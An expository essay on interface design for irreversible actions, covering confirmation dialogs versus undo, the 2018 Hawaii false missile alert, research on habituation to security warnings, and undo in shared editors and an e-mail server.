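Norman suggests that a dialog should display both the action and the object prominently, perhaps by enlarging the object or changing its colour, and offer the choices "cancel" and "do it". *Confirmation Dialog*, a critique of such prompts, says Windows 10 followed this advice only in part. When a user permanently deleted one file, the dialog showed its name and some details. When she deleted two, it showed only the phrase "these 2 items". Someone who had selected the wrong two files would see the correct number but have no way of checking the names.

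Designers can also change the button labels. *Nobody Reads your Dialog Boxes* (ignore the code, 2008) recommends verbs such as "Delete" in place of "Yes" and "No", so that people who read only the button still learn what it does. This helps someone who pressed the wrong command, but it does little for someone who chose the wrong file, because she did mean to delete a file.

UXmatters' *Are You Sure Versus Undo Design and Technology* (2020) describes a list in which tapping "Remove" turned the item's row into a request for confirmation. People who accidentally tapped twice could answer the request before they saw it, so the designer made the program briefly ignore a second tap on the row, for as little as a tenth of a second. The design looked good and people responded well when asked about it, but there were always some users who deleted items by accident and others who failed to finish removing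 items they wanted to remove. The designer eventually switched to undo, which looks much the same on the screen. The account gives no error rates, but it is useful evidence because the designer wanted the confirmation step to work.

A stricter confirmation makes the user type something. In the online game Guild Wars, a player who wants to delete a character must type its name. Interface designer Aza Raskin argues in "Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo," published in *A List Apart*, that people then concentrate on the typing and forget to ask themselves whether they want to lose their work.

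Raskin's objection is strongest when the dialog displays the name to type. If the woman means to delete "report-old" but has selected "report", she can copy "report" from the dialog and lose the wrong file. If the dialog doesn't show the name, she will type "report-old" from memory, and the program can refuse because the names don't match. Typing from memory can therefore catch a wrong selection, but not a false belief about what is in the file. It would also be a great nuisance for everyday deletions, though Raskin accepts that the extra work matters little in Guild Wars, where players rarely delete a character.

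### What the system keeps, and for how long

Apple's Macintosh had a trash bin in 1984. Online services and e-mail programs have since added other ways to delay the permanent part of an action.

| Device | What the system keeps | For how long | What ends recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trash bin on a personal computer | The whole file | Usually until the owner empties the bin | Emptying, or a limit on the bin's size |
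| Soft deletion in an online service | The record, with a mark that hides it | A period that the service sets, such as 30 days | A clean-up program that removes marked records |
| Delayed sending of e-mail | The message, still unsent | Usually a few seconds | The end of the delay, when the message leaves |

A bin gives only limited protection against mistaken deletion. On early versions of the Macintosh system, the Trash emptied itself when the user shut the computer down. The Windows Recycle Bin has a maximum size and removes its oldest files to make room for new ones. Files too large for the bin bypass it. People who empty the bin to free disk space can lose files they deleted by mistake and have not yet missed.

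Emptying the bin is therefore the step that needs confirmation. As the blog *ignore the code* pointed out, Windows in 2008 asked for confirmation both when a user moved a file to the bin and when she emptied it. The first prompt protected her from an action she could already reverse, and it gave her daily practice in clicking "Yes" before she saw the second.

Developers who commented on Raskin's article described implementing soft deletion in online services by adding a database column that marks a record as deleted, so that the program stops displaying it. One had been doing this for some time, with occasional clean-ups, but had never given his users an undo command, so they couldn't recover deleted items that were still in his database. The woman with the missing appendix needs the record to survive, a command that restores it, and some way to know that the command exists.

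Keeping deleted data also reduces privacy, because people sometimes delete things to be rid of them. Another commenter proposed telling users how long they have to undo an action, for example ten minutes. He added that people who wrongly destroy their work almost always realize it within a second or two, so undoing the last action is enough. That is plausible for slips with a visible result, but ten minutes would not have saved Scott Adams's comments unless he had looked at the public page in that time. Gmail, which Raskin praises, covers both errors noticed immediately and errors noticed later. It shows an undo link as soon as the user deletes a message, then keeps the message in the trash for 30 days. The woman who learns after a month that her appendix is gone would be right at the end of that period.

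A bin also shows people what they have deleted. Raskin says he sometimes deleted the wrong event in Google Calendar, which at the time had a warning but no undo, and was unsure which event he had lost.

Gmail's "Undo Send" delays a message rather than reversing its delivery. Gmail holds the message for a period the sender sets, up to 30 seconds, and she can cancel it before it goes out. This is long enough to catch a missing attachment or a wrong address that she notices as she clicks, but not a letter she regrets the next morning. Longer delays would catch more, but one of Raskin's readers objected that people increasingly used e-mail for urgent business and would resent any wait.

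### The Raskins' rule and its exceptions

Aza Raskin's father, Jef Raskin, who began the Macintosh project at Apple, had argued against warnings in his book *The Humane Interface*. According to Salon, he reasoned that habit leads people to click "OK" even when they should click "Cancel". Aza Raskin argued that making warnings louder does not solve this, because people then hurry even more to dismiss them. He concluded, "Never use a warning when you mean undo."

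Platt, in *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine*, goes further and thinks that confirmation dialogs should not exist anywhere. He writes that he has never gratefully clicked "No" or seen anyone else do so. Norman's story about the Command key is a counterexample, though Platt could easily have missed such events if they are rare. The Raskins' rule is more defensible because it applies only where undo is possible. A commenter on Platt's article scrolled one option too far on his phone and deleted a contact, with no warning or undo. He thought even a warning would have been better than nothing.

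SAP's *Prompts in Dialog Boxes*, a guideline from the business software company, reserves confirmation dialogs for actions that may be destructive or irreversible, as MIT's notes do. The dialog should explain the implications and offer alternatives, including cancelling. Scott Adams could have learned from such an explanation that there was only one database, so SAP's dialog has some chance of preventing mistakes.

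The two positions agree once the size of the loss enters the calculation. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *s* the share of wrong actions that the question catches, *L* the time lost if it goes ahead, and *c* the time taken to answer. The question saves time on average if

*p* × *s* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose that one deletion in 100 is wrong, that a confirmation question catches one in ten of those, and that answering takes two seconds. The question then saves time only if a wrong deletion would lose the user more than 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. If the file is in a bin and the user can fetch it in 30 seconds, the question wastes time. If deletion would destroy a day's work, the question is well worth two seconds. The share of wrong deletions that the question catches, *s*, probably falls each time people answer it and find that nothing was wrong. Security researchers have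 measured this habituation with browser warnings and similar messages. Confirming only rare and irreversible actions keeps *s* higher for them.

The formula also assumes that *p* stays the same when people know a question is coming. Mikesell (2007), in *A really good article on software usability*, a message to a Linux mailing list, doubted this from his own experience with "rm", a command that deletes files. He said that if he expected a second chance, he would not think much before pressing Enter, and would then type "y" out of habit. He did look before sending an e-mail, because he had learned that he couldn't call it back. If he kept his "rm" habit on a computer where the command deletes without asking, he would have no second chance to notice an error. This is only one man's account, but it illustrates the kind of extra risk-taking that Dix and colleagues suspected undo of causing.

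Sometimes a designer can show people the object of their action in a way that is hard to overlook. MIT CSAIL's *Lecture 7 Safety* describes Facemail, a research system that displays the faces of the people who will receive an e-mail. Someone who clicks "Reply All" by accident sees many faces instead of the one she expected. She doesn't have to respond to the display, and it looks different when she has made an error, whereas a confirmation dialog looks much the same every time.

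### The false missile alert in Hawaii

On 13 January 2018, during a drill at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency, a warning officer sent a real alert to phones and broadcasters across the state. It read, "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL." The software had asked him whether he was sure he wanted to send it, and he had clicked yes.

Investigators at first could not tell whether he had made a slip or a mistake. In January, Next TV's *FCC: Human Error, Lack of Safeguards Led to Hawaii's False Alarm* reported that he claimed to have taken the drill for a real attack, but that the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) thought he might have known it was a drill and sent the alert by accident. By April, the FCC had concluded in its final report that he "believed that the missile threat was real", as quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's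 *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*.

His belief was understandable. A supervisor had started the drill by playing a recorded message that included both the word "exercise" and the phrase "this is not a drill". Civil Beat's *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice on Alert Drills* (2018) reports that the other workers understood that it was an exercise, and that the FCC later advised agencies not to use the phrase in practice sessions. The officer did not realize it was an exercise, so when the software asked whether he was sure, he truthfully answered yes, and he would have given the same answer to any number of similar questions.

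The FCC also criticised the software. UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) reports two of its objections, that drills and real alerts had the same interface and confirmation message, and that one employee could both issue and confirm a real alert.

The shared interface matters most for slips. Suppose an officer knows he is in a drill but picks the real alert from the menu by accident. He then sees the same question, in the same words, that he has answered in every previous drill, so it doesn't surprise him the way the dialog surprised Norman when he pressed the wrong key. A separate screen for real alerts, with a question that mentioned every phone in the state, would give him a good chance of stopping. It would probably not have stopped the officer in January, who wanted to reach every phone in the state. UXmatters similarly says that the design could easily lead to slips,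 even if the actual error was a mistake.

A second person might well have stopped him. He held the same mistaken belief when he clicked the second time, but a colleague who had understood the recording would have believed it was an exercise. After the alert, the agency began to require two people to approve each one. Norman warns that extra checkers can make errors more likely, because each relies on the others to be careful, and he recommends that two people go through a checklist together. For an alert, the useful question for the second person is "Is this an exercise?" If he is asked only whether the message is ready to send, he can answer correctly and still approve a false alarm.

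Holding the alert for a minute, as an e-mail program holds a message, would have been more dangerous because people have only minutes to shelter from a real missile. The officer would not have canceled the alert in that time, since he still believed the attack was real. A delay would have helped only if the other people in the room could see that a live alert was waiting to go out.

The agency could not take the alert back once it was sent. *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report* (Hara, 2018), the state's plan for improvements, records that the alert went out through a federal warning system, which passes such messages to broadcasters and phone companies. People read it within moments, which is an external effect, meaning one outside what a system can restore. At 8:12, five minutes after the alert, the agency cancelled it, which stopped further transmission but did not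 tell people who had already received it that it was false.

Those people needed compensation, a new action that offsets an effect nobody can undo, which in this case meant a correction. The FCC found that the state had no plan for a false alarm or for correcting one. According to Benton's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, the agency made the first authoritative announcement on social media at 8:20. The correction through the alert system came 38 minutes after the false alert, at 8:45. People who relied on phone alerts therefore waited 25 minutes longer than those who saw the announcement on social media right away.

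Hawaii's emergency management agency realized its mistake very quickly, according to an FCC statement the following month, so slow detection did not cause the delay. The state's own investigation blamed poor software design, weak management controls and human factors for both the alert and the slow response, according to NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*.

The agency violated the principle of commensurate effort, because one person could send the alert with a few clicks, while retracting it took several people more than half an hour. It could have written a correction in advance and made it as easy to send as the alert. People would still have been afraid for the first few minutes, but the staff knew there was no missile for most of the 38 minutes before the correction went out.

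## Security warnings and the measurement of habituation

Browsers and phones show security warnings that ask people many similar questions, only a few of which matter. This repetition can lead to habituation, in which a person responds less to a message because she has seen it many times.

Habituation is hard to measure because people can click through a warning for different reasons. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, point out that someone who does so may have ignored the warning, or may have decided that it was a false alarm or that her computer was safe. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to observe something besides the click, such as how long she took, where she looked or what reason she gives.

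### Consent dialogs and app permissions

Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, tested 12 versions of a consent dialog, differing in wording and presentation, on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People were less likely to consent when the dialog asked politely or when its button labels suggested that the choice was voluntary. The effect of politeness was the opposite of what social psychologists had found elsewhere. Böhme and Köpsell's explanation is that people are used to licence agreements, which many programs require them to accept before use, and that the more a dialog looks like one, the more readily people accept it without reading.

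Another possible explanation is that a label that makes a choice sound voluntary also tells careful readers they may refuse, which could reduce consent even among people who had no habit. Böhme and Köpsell therefore used response times and visits to the online help to distinguish considered answers from automatic ones. They still conclude only that participants "seem to be habituated". If they are right, people carry habits from one program to another, and may respond even to a dialog they see only once with an answer they learned elsewhere.

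Before installing an Android app, a user saw a list of the permissions it requested, such as access to her contacts, and could accept them all or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online in 2011, and 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they downloaded an app. People may misremember or exaggerate their caution, so the researchers also watched 25 people install a coupon app on their own phones and asked them afterwards what the last page had contained.

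Of the 24 people who could be classified, four had looked at the app permissions. Ten had not looked but knew the page listed them, and the other ten did not know the list existed. Three of the ten who knew about the list volunteered that they used to read it but had stopped. One woman had worried about apps that asked for her location, but gradually stopped worrying because so many did.

Those few people describe habituation, but most of the others may never have responded to the list in the first place, so their response could not have weakened. Two who did not know about the list thought the page contained legal terms and had never read it, which resembles the habit Böhme and Köpsell suspected. Reading it might not have helped much, since only eight of 302 survey respondents correctly answered three questions about what permissions mean.

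### Attention over days and weeks

Anderson and her colleagues at Brigham Young University used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in brain activity, to look for habituation in the brain. Activity in the visual processing centres dropped dramatically after only the second exposure to a warning, according to the abstract reproduced by the security writer Schneier (2015) in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, also tested a "polymorphic" warning, which changes its appearance between exposures. Both the brain scans and a separate mouse-tracking experiment showed much less habituation to it than to conventional warnings.

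Members of the same group then extended the work to a five-day working week. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned 15 people each day while a camera tracked their eyes. Each person saw 40 warnings four times a day. Twenty stayed the same, and the other 20 took a different form each time, with an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. The researchers mixed in pictures of ordinary software, including new ones every day, to separate habituation from tiredness.

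A person's eyes came to rest on a warning 9.1 times on average on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth, with attention only partly recovering overnight. Attention fell more slowly for warnings that changed. However, people in the scanner only rated how severe each warning was and had nothing to install or protect.

In their second experiment, Vance and colleagues measured what people did. Students used their own Android phones to download and rank three apps each weekday for three weeks from an app store the researchers had built. The researchers told them that the store was independent and that some apps might be dangerous. The rule was not to install any app that asked to charge purchases to their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. Students had to pass a quiz on this rule before they started, and the instructions warned that they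 could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many such apps.

The results cover 102 students, who saw about five permission warnings per weekday. Of the 7,248 warnings, 2,695 listed a forbidden permission. Students whose warnings always looked the same refused 87% of the apps with forbidden permissions at the start and 55% at the end, while students whose warnings kept changing went from 87% to 76%.

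In the researchers' statistical model, each additional warning reduced the odds of refusing a forbidden app (the chance of refusing divided by the chance of installing) by about 2.7% if the warning's appearance stayed the same, and by about 1.2% if it changed. At 2.7% per warning, the odds fall by 85% after 70 warnings, about the number each student saw in three weeks.

### Separating habit from a decision

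The students may have refused less often because they learned from experience. Someone who installed a forbidden app and suffered no harm could sensibly conclude that the rule did not matter much. The number of refusals would then fall just as it would with habituation.

Two findings count against this as a full explanation. After the three weeks, the students still reported a concern of 6.03 on a seven-point scale about the forbidden permissions, compared with 1.97 for harmless ones. The comparison between the two groups is stronger evidence. The researchers assigned students to the groups at random, and both groups saw the same kinds of permission and installed apps without harm. A student who had decided that the rule was pointless would have no reason to change her mind because a warning looked different. Attention therefore best explains the 21-point difference between the groups at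 the end. The 11-point fall in the group with changing warnings could be due to habituation, learning or both.

Researchers can also change the content of a familiar dialog and see who notices. Vance and colleagues describe an online experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which people saw the same dialog many times in quick succession before its message changed. Only 14% recognized the change immediately. People have to know what a message says to make a reasoned decision to dismiss it, so the other 86% were responding to the message they remembered. Because the repetition was so rapid, the figure is a poor estimate of how often people would miss a change in ordinary use, but the experiment leaves little doubt that repetition caused them to miss it.

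Laboratory studies are also biased, because some participants ignore warnings for reasons that would not apply at home. Akhawe and Felt cite one study in which 46% of participants said they had clicked through a browser warning because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

### Warnings that most people heed

Akhawe and Felt studied warnings outside the laboratory. They analysed about 25 million warnings from May and June 2013, using data that the browsers Firefox and Chrome collected from users who had agreed to share it. A malware warning means that a site may infect the user's computer, and a phishing warning means that it may try to trick the user into giving away passwords or other details. A certificate warning means that the browser could not verify a site's identity, which may indicate an attack but often results from a badly configured site. The table gives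 the share of each type of warning that users clicked through.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In five of the six cases, most people heeded the warning, which is evidence against the view that users dismiss every security message by reflex. People heeded the Firefox and Chrome certificate warnings at very different rates, which suggested to Akhawe and Felt that design matters a great deal. Firefox's warning showed a policeman and used the word "untrusted", and Chrome's did neither.

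But the researchers did not assign people to browsers, and they identified other reasons for the gap. Chrome did not let users bypass certificate warnings on some important sites, such as PayPal, where people might have been most cautious. This could account for up to 15 of the 37 points. Firefox also remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit, so the same behavior could produce different rates. If a user leaves one site after a warning but visits another nine times, clicking through any warnings, Chrome records nine clicks out of ten warnings, or 90%, and Firefox records one out of two, or 50%.

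Better evidence for the effect of design comes from a laboratory study by Sunshine and colleagues, which Akhawe and Felt also describe. When participants tried to reach their bank's website, 90% clicked through the certificate warnings in Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7, but only 55% in Firefox 3. The laboratory setting probably inflated all three figures, but it should have affected them similarly.

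The certificate data also contain signs of both habit and thought. Among Chrome users, 47% of those who clicked through had decided within 1.5 seconds, while the same share of those who left took 3.5 seconds. People clicked through the most common error, an unknown certificate issuer, faster and more often than the others, which Akhawe and Felt see as a sign of warning fatigue. Some of those fast clicks may have been informed, though, because people who regularly visit a site with a faulty certificate already know what the warning contains. In Firefox, 21.3% of the people who opened the dialog for trusting a site unticked the box that would have made their decision permanent, which suggests they were not acting by reflex.

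In *An experience sampling study of user reactions to browser warnings*, Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users as they encountered real warnings, and asked why they had heeded or ignored them. Users gave many reasons, which depended on the context. The researchers found no single failure, including habituation, that explained most bad decisions in modern browsers, and concluded that designers would have to correct a range of smaller misunderstandings. Self-reported reasons are imperfect evidence, since people who clicked by reflex may invent a reason when asked, or may dismiss the survey as quickly as they dismissed the warning.

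This result need not conflict with the experiments by Vance and colleagues. Their students saw about five similar warnings a day, but most people rarely see a malware warning. Malware warnings are also almost always correct, because the browsers base them on a list with very few errors, while certificate warnings are often false alarms. People seem most likely to ignore a message when it is both frequent and usually wrong.

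### Remedies and their measured effects

Changing a warning's appearance is the remedy with the best evidence over time. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, found that its advantage lasted throughout their five-day experiment. In the later field experiment, the advantage lasted for three weeks and affected which apps people installed. No study has measured whether people would get used to the changes themselves after a year. Changing the appearance may also do little for people who don't understand the warning, as was true of most Android users in the survey by Felt and colleagues.

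A designer can instead draw attention to the field that matters, much as Norman suggested enlarging the file name in a deletion dialog. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues highlighted a field that contained nothing useful while people got used to a dialog, then put critical information in it. Some of their designs only changed how the field looked, while others also forced a delay by briefly blocking the risky choice. People who saw the blocking designs were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as people who saw the ordinary dialog. However, participants knew the dialogs were part of an experiment, and the study does not show whether the advantage would last for weeks.

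The delay probably helps only if it directs people to the information they need. Akhawe and Felt found little sign that extra effort alone deters anyone. Chrome users bypassed malware and phishing warnings more often than Firefox users, even though Chrome required two clicks and Firefox only one. Firefox's certificate warning took three clicks to bypass, and 84% of users who made the first two also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once, when they see a warning, and then carry out that decision however many clicks it takes. The comparison is between different browsers, so it is not conclusive.

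The remaining remedy is to show fewer warnings, which addresses the cause of habituation. In another experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, showing a dialog more often cut the share of people who immediately recognized a change in it to about a third. Breaks from warnings may also help. In the field experiment by Vance and colleagues, the odds of refusing a forbidden app were about 2.2 times as high after a break of a day or more, but this estimate is rough and the true effect could be close to zero.

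Designers can often remove warnings without removing protection. Between 38% and 56% of the certificate warnings that Akhawe and Felt recorded were due only to an unknown issuer. They note that checking certificates by comparing what several observers on the network see would eliminate these warnings. Firefox also avoids repeated warnings by storing the sites a person has chosen to trust, but if she trusts a dangerous site once, Firefox will not warn her again.

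### When one request in 1,000 is harmful

Even a person who never gets used to warnings has to decide whether reading them is worth her time. The answer depends on the base rate, the share of requests that are harmful. The numbers in the following example are illustrative, except those from the field experiment.

Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful, and that a person catches 80% of the harmful ones if she reads every request carefully and none if she approves them by reflex. If she loses an hour for each harmful request that gets through, careful reading saves an average of 0.001 × 0.8 × 3,600, or about 2.9 seconds, per request. As with a question about a deletion, careful reading is worthwhile only if it takes less extra time than it saves. The table shows how this limit changes with the base rate and the size of the loss.

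| Share of requests that are harmful | Harmless requests for each harmful one | Longest worthwhile reading time, loss of one hour | Longest worthwhile reading time, loss of eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 288 seconds | 2,304 seconds |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 29 seconds | 230 seconds |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 2.9 seconds | 23 seconds |

If she needs ten seconds to read a request, reading 1,000 of them takes about 2 hours and 47 minutes and saves her an average of 48 minutes. It therefore makes sense for her to approve everything without reading it, and training her or urging her to be careful wouldn't change that. If the harmful request would make her lose a day's work, she should read every request. But she can't read requests only when the stakes are high unless she can tell how much is at stake before reading them.

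The same arithmetic limits which remedies are worthwhile. In the field experiment, changing the appearance of warnings raised the final refusal rate by 21 points. If 1 in 1,000 warnings is for a harmful request and approving that request loses an hour, this improvement saves 0.001 × 0.21 × 3,600, or about 0.8 seconds per warning. An animation that delayed people by a second would therefore take more time than it saved. A forced three-second delay on every request would too, even if it made people catch 80% of the harmful ones.

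Habituation makes the problem worse because the first harmful request usually comes after many harmless ones. If one request in 1,000 were harmful and requests came at the field experiment's rate of about five per weekday, a harmful one would arrive on average once in ten months. There is a 93% chance (0.999⁷⁰) that the first 70 requests would all be harmless. After that many warnings, the students whose warnings never changed were refusing only 55% of forbidden apps, even though more than a third of their warnings had listed a forbidden permission. Someone who has never seen a harmful request has even less reason to stay alert.

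Raising the base rate does more than any of the changes to the warning itself. Suppose the system approves 90% of the harmless requests without asking, but also 10% of the harmful ones. Out of every 1,000 requests, the person sees about 101, and reading them at ten seconds each takes her 17 minutes. She catches 80% of the harmful requests she sees, or 72% of all of them, which saves her an average of 43 minutes. Careful reading is now worth her time, even though the system lets some harmful requests through.

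## Undo after other people have reacted: shared editors and an e-mail server

A system that asks people fewer questions will let some wrong actions through, and people then need a way to reverse them. Undo in a word processor is fairly simple because only one person is working on the document. When several people share a document or a server, someone may have changed or read the result before anyone tries to undo it. Restoring the earlier state can erase their later changes, and it can't undo the fact that they read the result.

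### Global and local undo

Suppose Ann and Bob are editing a notice at the same time. It reads "The hall is booked. Doors open at noon." Ann inserts "Lunch is free." between the two sentences. Bob knows this is wrong and changes it to "Lunch is not free." Ann doesn't see his change. She decides that the notice shouldn't mention lunch and presses undo.

The editor can treat her command as a global undo, which reverses the latest change by anyone, or a local undo, which reverses the latest change by the person who gives the command. Global undo would delete Bob's "not" and restore the promise of a free lunch. This would satisfy neither Ann, who wanted the sentence gone, nor Bob, who wanted it corrected.

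When Prakash and Knister proposed a method for local undo in *Undoing Actions in Collaborative Work* (1992), most shared editors had no undo, and the few that did generally offered only global undo. They built both kinds into DistEdit, a toolkit for making group text editors. Their 1994 paper, *A Framework for Undoing Actions in Collaborative Systems*, reported that global undo often confused people. A user can't predict its effect, because the latest change may be in a part of the document that she isn't looking at. If two people act at the same moment, their computers may even record the two changes in different orders, so there is no single latest change.

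Prakash and Knister found global undo useful when a whole group wanted to discard its recent work, or when everyone was looking at the same passage and taking turns editing it. They describe their experience as preliminary and give no figures, but their reasons should apply to any editor where people work on different parts of a document.

Someone who knows what the latest change is can still undo the wrong one if another user makes a change first. In *A General Multi-User Undo/Redo Model*, Choudhary and Dewan give the example of two people editing a budget. One decides to undo an accidental change to the total, but the other hides a row before he can. The first person's undo then brings the row back and leaves the total wrong. Choudhary and Dewan propose letting users mark the command they want to reverse, so that anything that happens in the meantime does not change which command is undone.

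### How an editor detects conflicts

Local undo picks the right change, but the editor must then work out how to reverse it. The editor keeps a history list, much like the active script in single-user undo, and labels each operation with the name of the person who performed it. Ann's entry records that she inserted 15 characters, including a space, starting at position 21. Simply deleting 15 characters from position 21 would not reverse this, because Bob has added four characters inside her sentence. It would leave "The hall is booked. ee. Doors open at noon."

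A change elsewhere in the notice can cause the same trouble. If Bob had left Ann's sentence alone and typed "Welcome!" and a space at the top, her sentence would have moved to position 30. Deleting 15 characters starting at position 21 would then produce "The hall isis free."

Prakash and Knister solve this by moving Ann's insertion to the end of the history list, swapping it with each later operation in turn. The editor adjusts the positions at each swap so that the final document stays the same. In the "Welcome!" case, the swapped history has Bob inserting his greeting first and Ann then inserting her sentence at position 30. Her insertion is now the last operation, so the editor can reverse it by deleting 15 characters starting at position 30.

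Some operations cannot be swapped. Bob could not have put "not" inside Ann's sentence before the sentence existed, so the two operations conflict. The programmer has to supply rules for which operations conflict and how to adjust the others. In a drawing program, for example, two operations conflict if they concern the same circle. Prakash and Knister show what goes wrong without such a rule, using an example in which one person doubles a circle's radius from 6 to 12 and another then sets it to 4. If the first person's undo halves the radius, the circle ends up with a radius of 2, a size it has never had.

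Abowd and Dix (1992) studied the same problem with a formal model in *Giving undo attention*. In *Moving Between Contexts*, Dix explains that local undo has a clear meaning when two commands commute, that is, give the same result in either order. He adds that whether they commute depends on how the system describes them. If someone types at the top of the page first, "insert at position 21" gives a different result, but "insert at Ann's cursor" does not, because the cursor moves with the text.

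The table shows what the notice would say after Ann presses undo, depending on what the editor does.

| What the editor does | Resulting notice |
|---|---|
| Reverses the latest change by anyone | The hall is booked. Lunch is free. Doors open at noon. |
| Deletes 15 characters from the old position | The hall is booked. ee. Doors open at noon. |
| Deletes only the characters that Ann typed | The hall is booked. not Doors open at noon. |
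| Detects a conflict and refuses | The hall is booked. Lunch is not free. Doors open at noon. |
| Reverses Ann's change and Bob's together | The hall is booked. Doors open at noon. |

Only the last option does what Ann wanted, and it does so by deleting Bob's work. Bob probably wouldn't mind losing one word that makes no sense without Ann's sentence, but he might object if he had added the price and the caterer's phone number.

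DistEdit takes the fourth option. It tells the user about the conflict, skips the operation, and lets her undo her next older change. Prakash and Knister say this was acceptable in practice because people usually work on different parts of a document. But if an editor recorded Ann's sentence as 15 separate one-character insertions, DistEdit's final rules would find no conflict, because they never treat two insertions as conflicting. Her undo would then succeed and leave the stray "not", as in the third option.

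Those rules took several attempts to get right. At first, DistEdit treated any two changes to neighbouring characters as a conflict. If Ann deleted a passage one character at a time and Bob then typed something just after it, she could not recover any of it. Her last deletion conflicted with Bob's typing, and each earlier deletion conflicted with the one after it. Users found this annoying because they saw no reason for the refusal. Prakash and Knister then relaxed the rules, but a user who deleted "b" and "c" from "abcd" and undid both deletions could end up with "acbd" without any warning. In the end, they had to record the exact point between two characters where each change took place.

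### Undo as the user's intention

The conflict rules cover only changes to the same part of a document. Prakash and Knister raise a harder case, in which one author rewrites the abstract of a paper and another reads it and then changes a later section. If the first author undoes her changes, the second author's changes may no longer make sense, even though they are in a different part of the paper. This raises the question of whether the editor should refuse the undo.

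According to Prakash and Knister, Abowd and Dix recommend that a system should not prevent people from undoing something if they could get the same effect by ordinary editing. The author could always retype the old abstract, so blocking the undo would only make her do it by hand. Prakash and Knister's experience with DistEdit led them to agree.

The recommendation fits Abowd and Dix's more general view that undo is primarily an intention that a system should support, and only secondarily a command. *Reflections on Undo* describes the system's undo as a function with a particular effect, and the user's undo as her intention to get back to an earlier situation, for which she can use any command. Ann intends to remove the remark about lunch. If the undo function doesn't remove it, she can select the sentence and delete it.

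It may even be better for her to do so, because she would see the word "not" as she selected the sentence. She could then ask Bob about it, or decide that people should know about the price after all. Dix writes in *Undo and History* that the formal analysis confirmed some "nasty cases" will always remain, which led to the suggestion that designers should concentrate on supporting people's own efforts to undo. When an editor finds a conflict, it could follow this advice by highlighting Ann's sentence with Bob's word in it and offering to delete both. Prakash and Knister suggest something similar but had not built it.

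These editors record only changes in their history lists, so they cannot detect whether a person has read a passage. An e-mail system built at the University of California, Berkeley, also records what people have seen.

### Rewind, repair and replay

*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) presents an undo system for the administrators of an e-mail server. It cites studies that attribute roughly 20% to 50% of system outages to operator error. In one example, an operator sets up a spam filter wrongly and the server loses legitimate mail until she finds the fault. She could restore the server from a backup, but this would also erase all the mail that arrived after the backup and everything users did with it.

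Their undo has three steps:

1. Rewind: the storage system returns the whole server, including its operating system, to a point before the error.
2. Repair: the operator changes whatever she likes, for example by correcting the filter or installing different mail software.
3. Replay: the undo system repeats what users and outside senders did after that point, this time on the repaired server.

Rewinding restores saved copies of the data instead of reversing each operation, because reversal would rely on the server having processed everything correctly, and it may not have. Replay has to repeat operations, since copying back the later data would overwrite the repair and bring the damage back.

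To make replay possible, Brown and Patterson put a proxy program between the server and its users. The proxy turns each relevant request into a record they call a verb. They defined 13 verbs for e-mail, including ones for delivering a message, fetching it and copying it to another folder. A verb records what the user asked for, not what the server did, so a request that a faulty server handled badly can be carried out correctly later.

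As in the shared editor, an instruction can point to the wrong place once the context has changed. Mail programs often identify a message by its position in a folder. If a repair removes one message, the command "delete message 5" may delete the wrong one. The proxy therefore gives each message a permanent identifier when it arrives and uses that identifier in its records.

The operator can also undo a rewind. The commercial storage system that Brown and Patterson used could restore an old copy in about 8 seconds, but this destroyed all the later copies. Word 6 had the same fault when it emptied its redo list. To keep the later copies, Brown and Patterson saved the current state first and copied the old files forward, which took almost ten minutes for a server with 10,000 users.

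### Messages that people have already read

Suppose a faulty filter lets through an advertisement that the corrected filter blocks. If nobody has opened it, it can disappear during replay. But a user who has read it will wonder where it went. Brown and Patterson therefore check only what people have already seen. They ignore most differences between the original run and the replay, which are usually the benefits of the repair.

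When Carol first opens a message, the system stores a short fingerprint of what she saw. During replay it fetches the message again and checks it against the fingerprint. A missing or altered message counts as an inconsistency, but a new message or a different order does not. The table shows how the design handles several kinds of inconsistency.

| What happened before the rewind | What changes in the replay | What the system does |
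|---|---|---|
| Carol read a message | The message is gone or its text is different | Puts a note in her mailbox that apologises and explains what changed and why |
| Carol read a message and deleted it | The message has different text | Typically cancels the deletion and tells her |
| Carol saved a message in a folder | The folder no longer exists | Recreates the folder inside a special "Lost&Found" folder |
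| Carol tried to create a folder and got an error | The server would now accept the name | Does not create the folder, since she has probably chosen another name |
| A sender got a final notice that delivery had failed | The server would now accept the message | Does not deliver it, since the sender may have responded in some other way |

The second row covers the problem that the shared editors could not detect. Suppose a faulty update garbled a message, and Carol took it for junk and deleted it. After the repair the message is readable, and she might want to keep it. The system can't determine why she deleted it, so it assumes that her decision may have depended on what she saw and keeps the message so that she can decide again. The assumption will sometimes be wrong, but then she only has to delete the message again.

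Brown and Patterson also delay one external effect, the final rejection notice, so that there is less to explain afterwards. If the server rejects a message, the sender is immediately told that delivery has failed but that the server will keep trying, typically for four hours. The operator can use that time to correct the fault and replay the delivery. The sender receives the final rejection only after that period.

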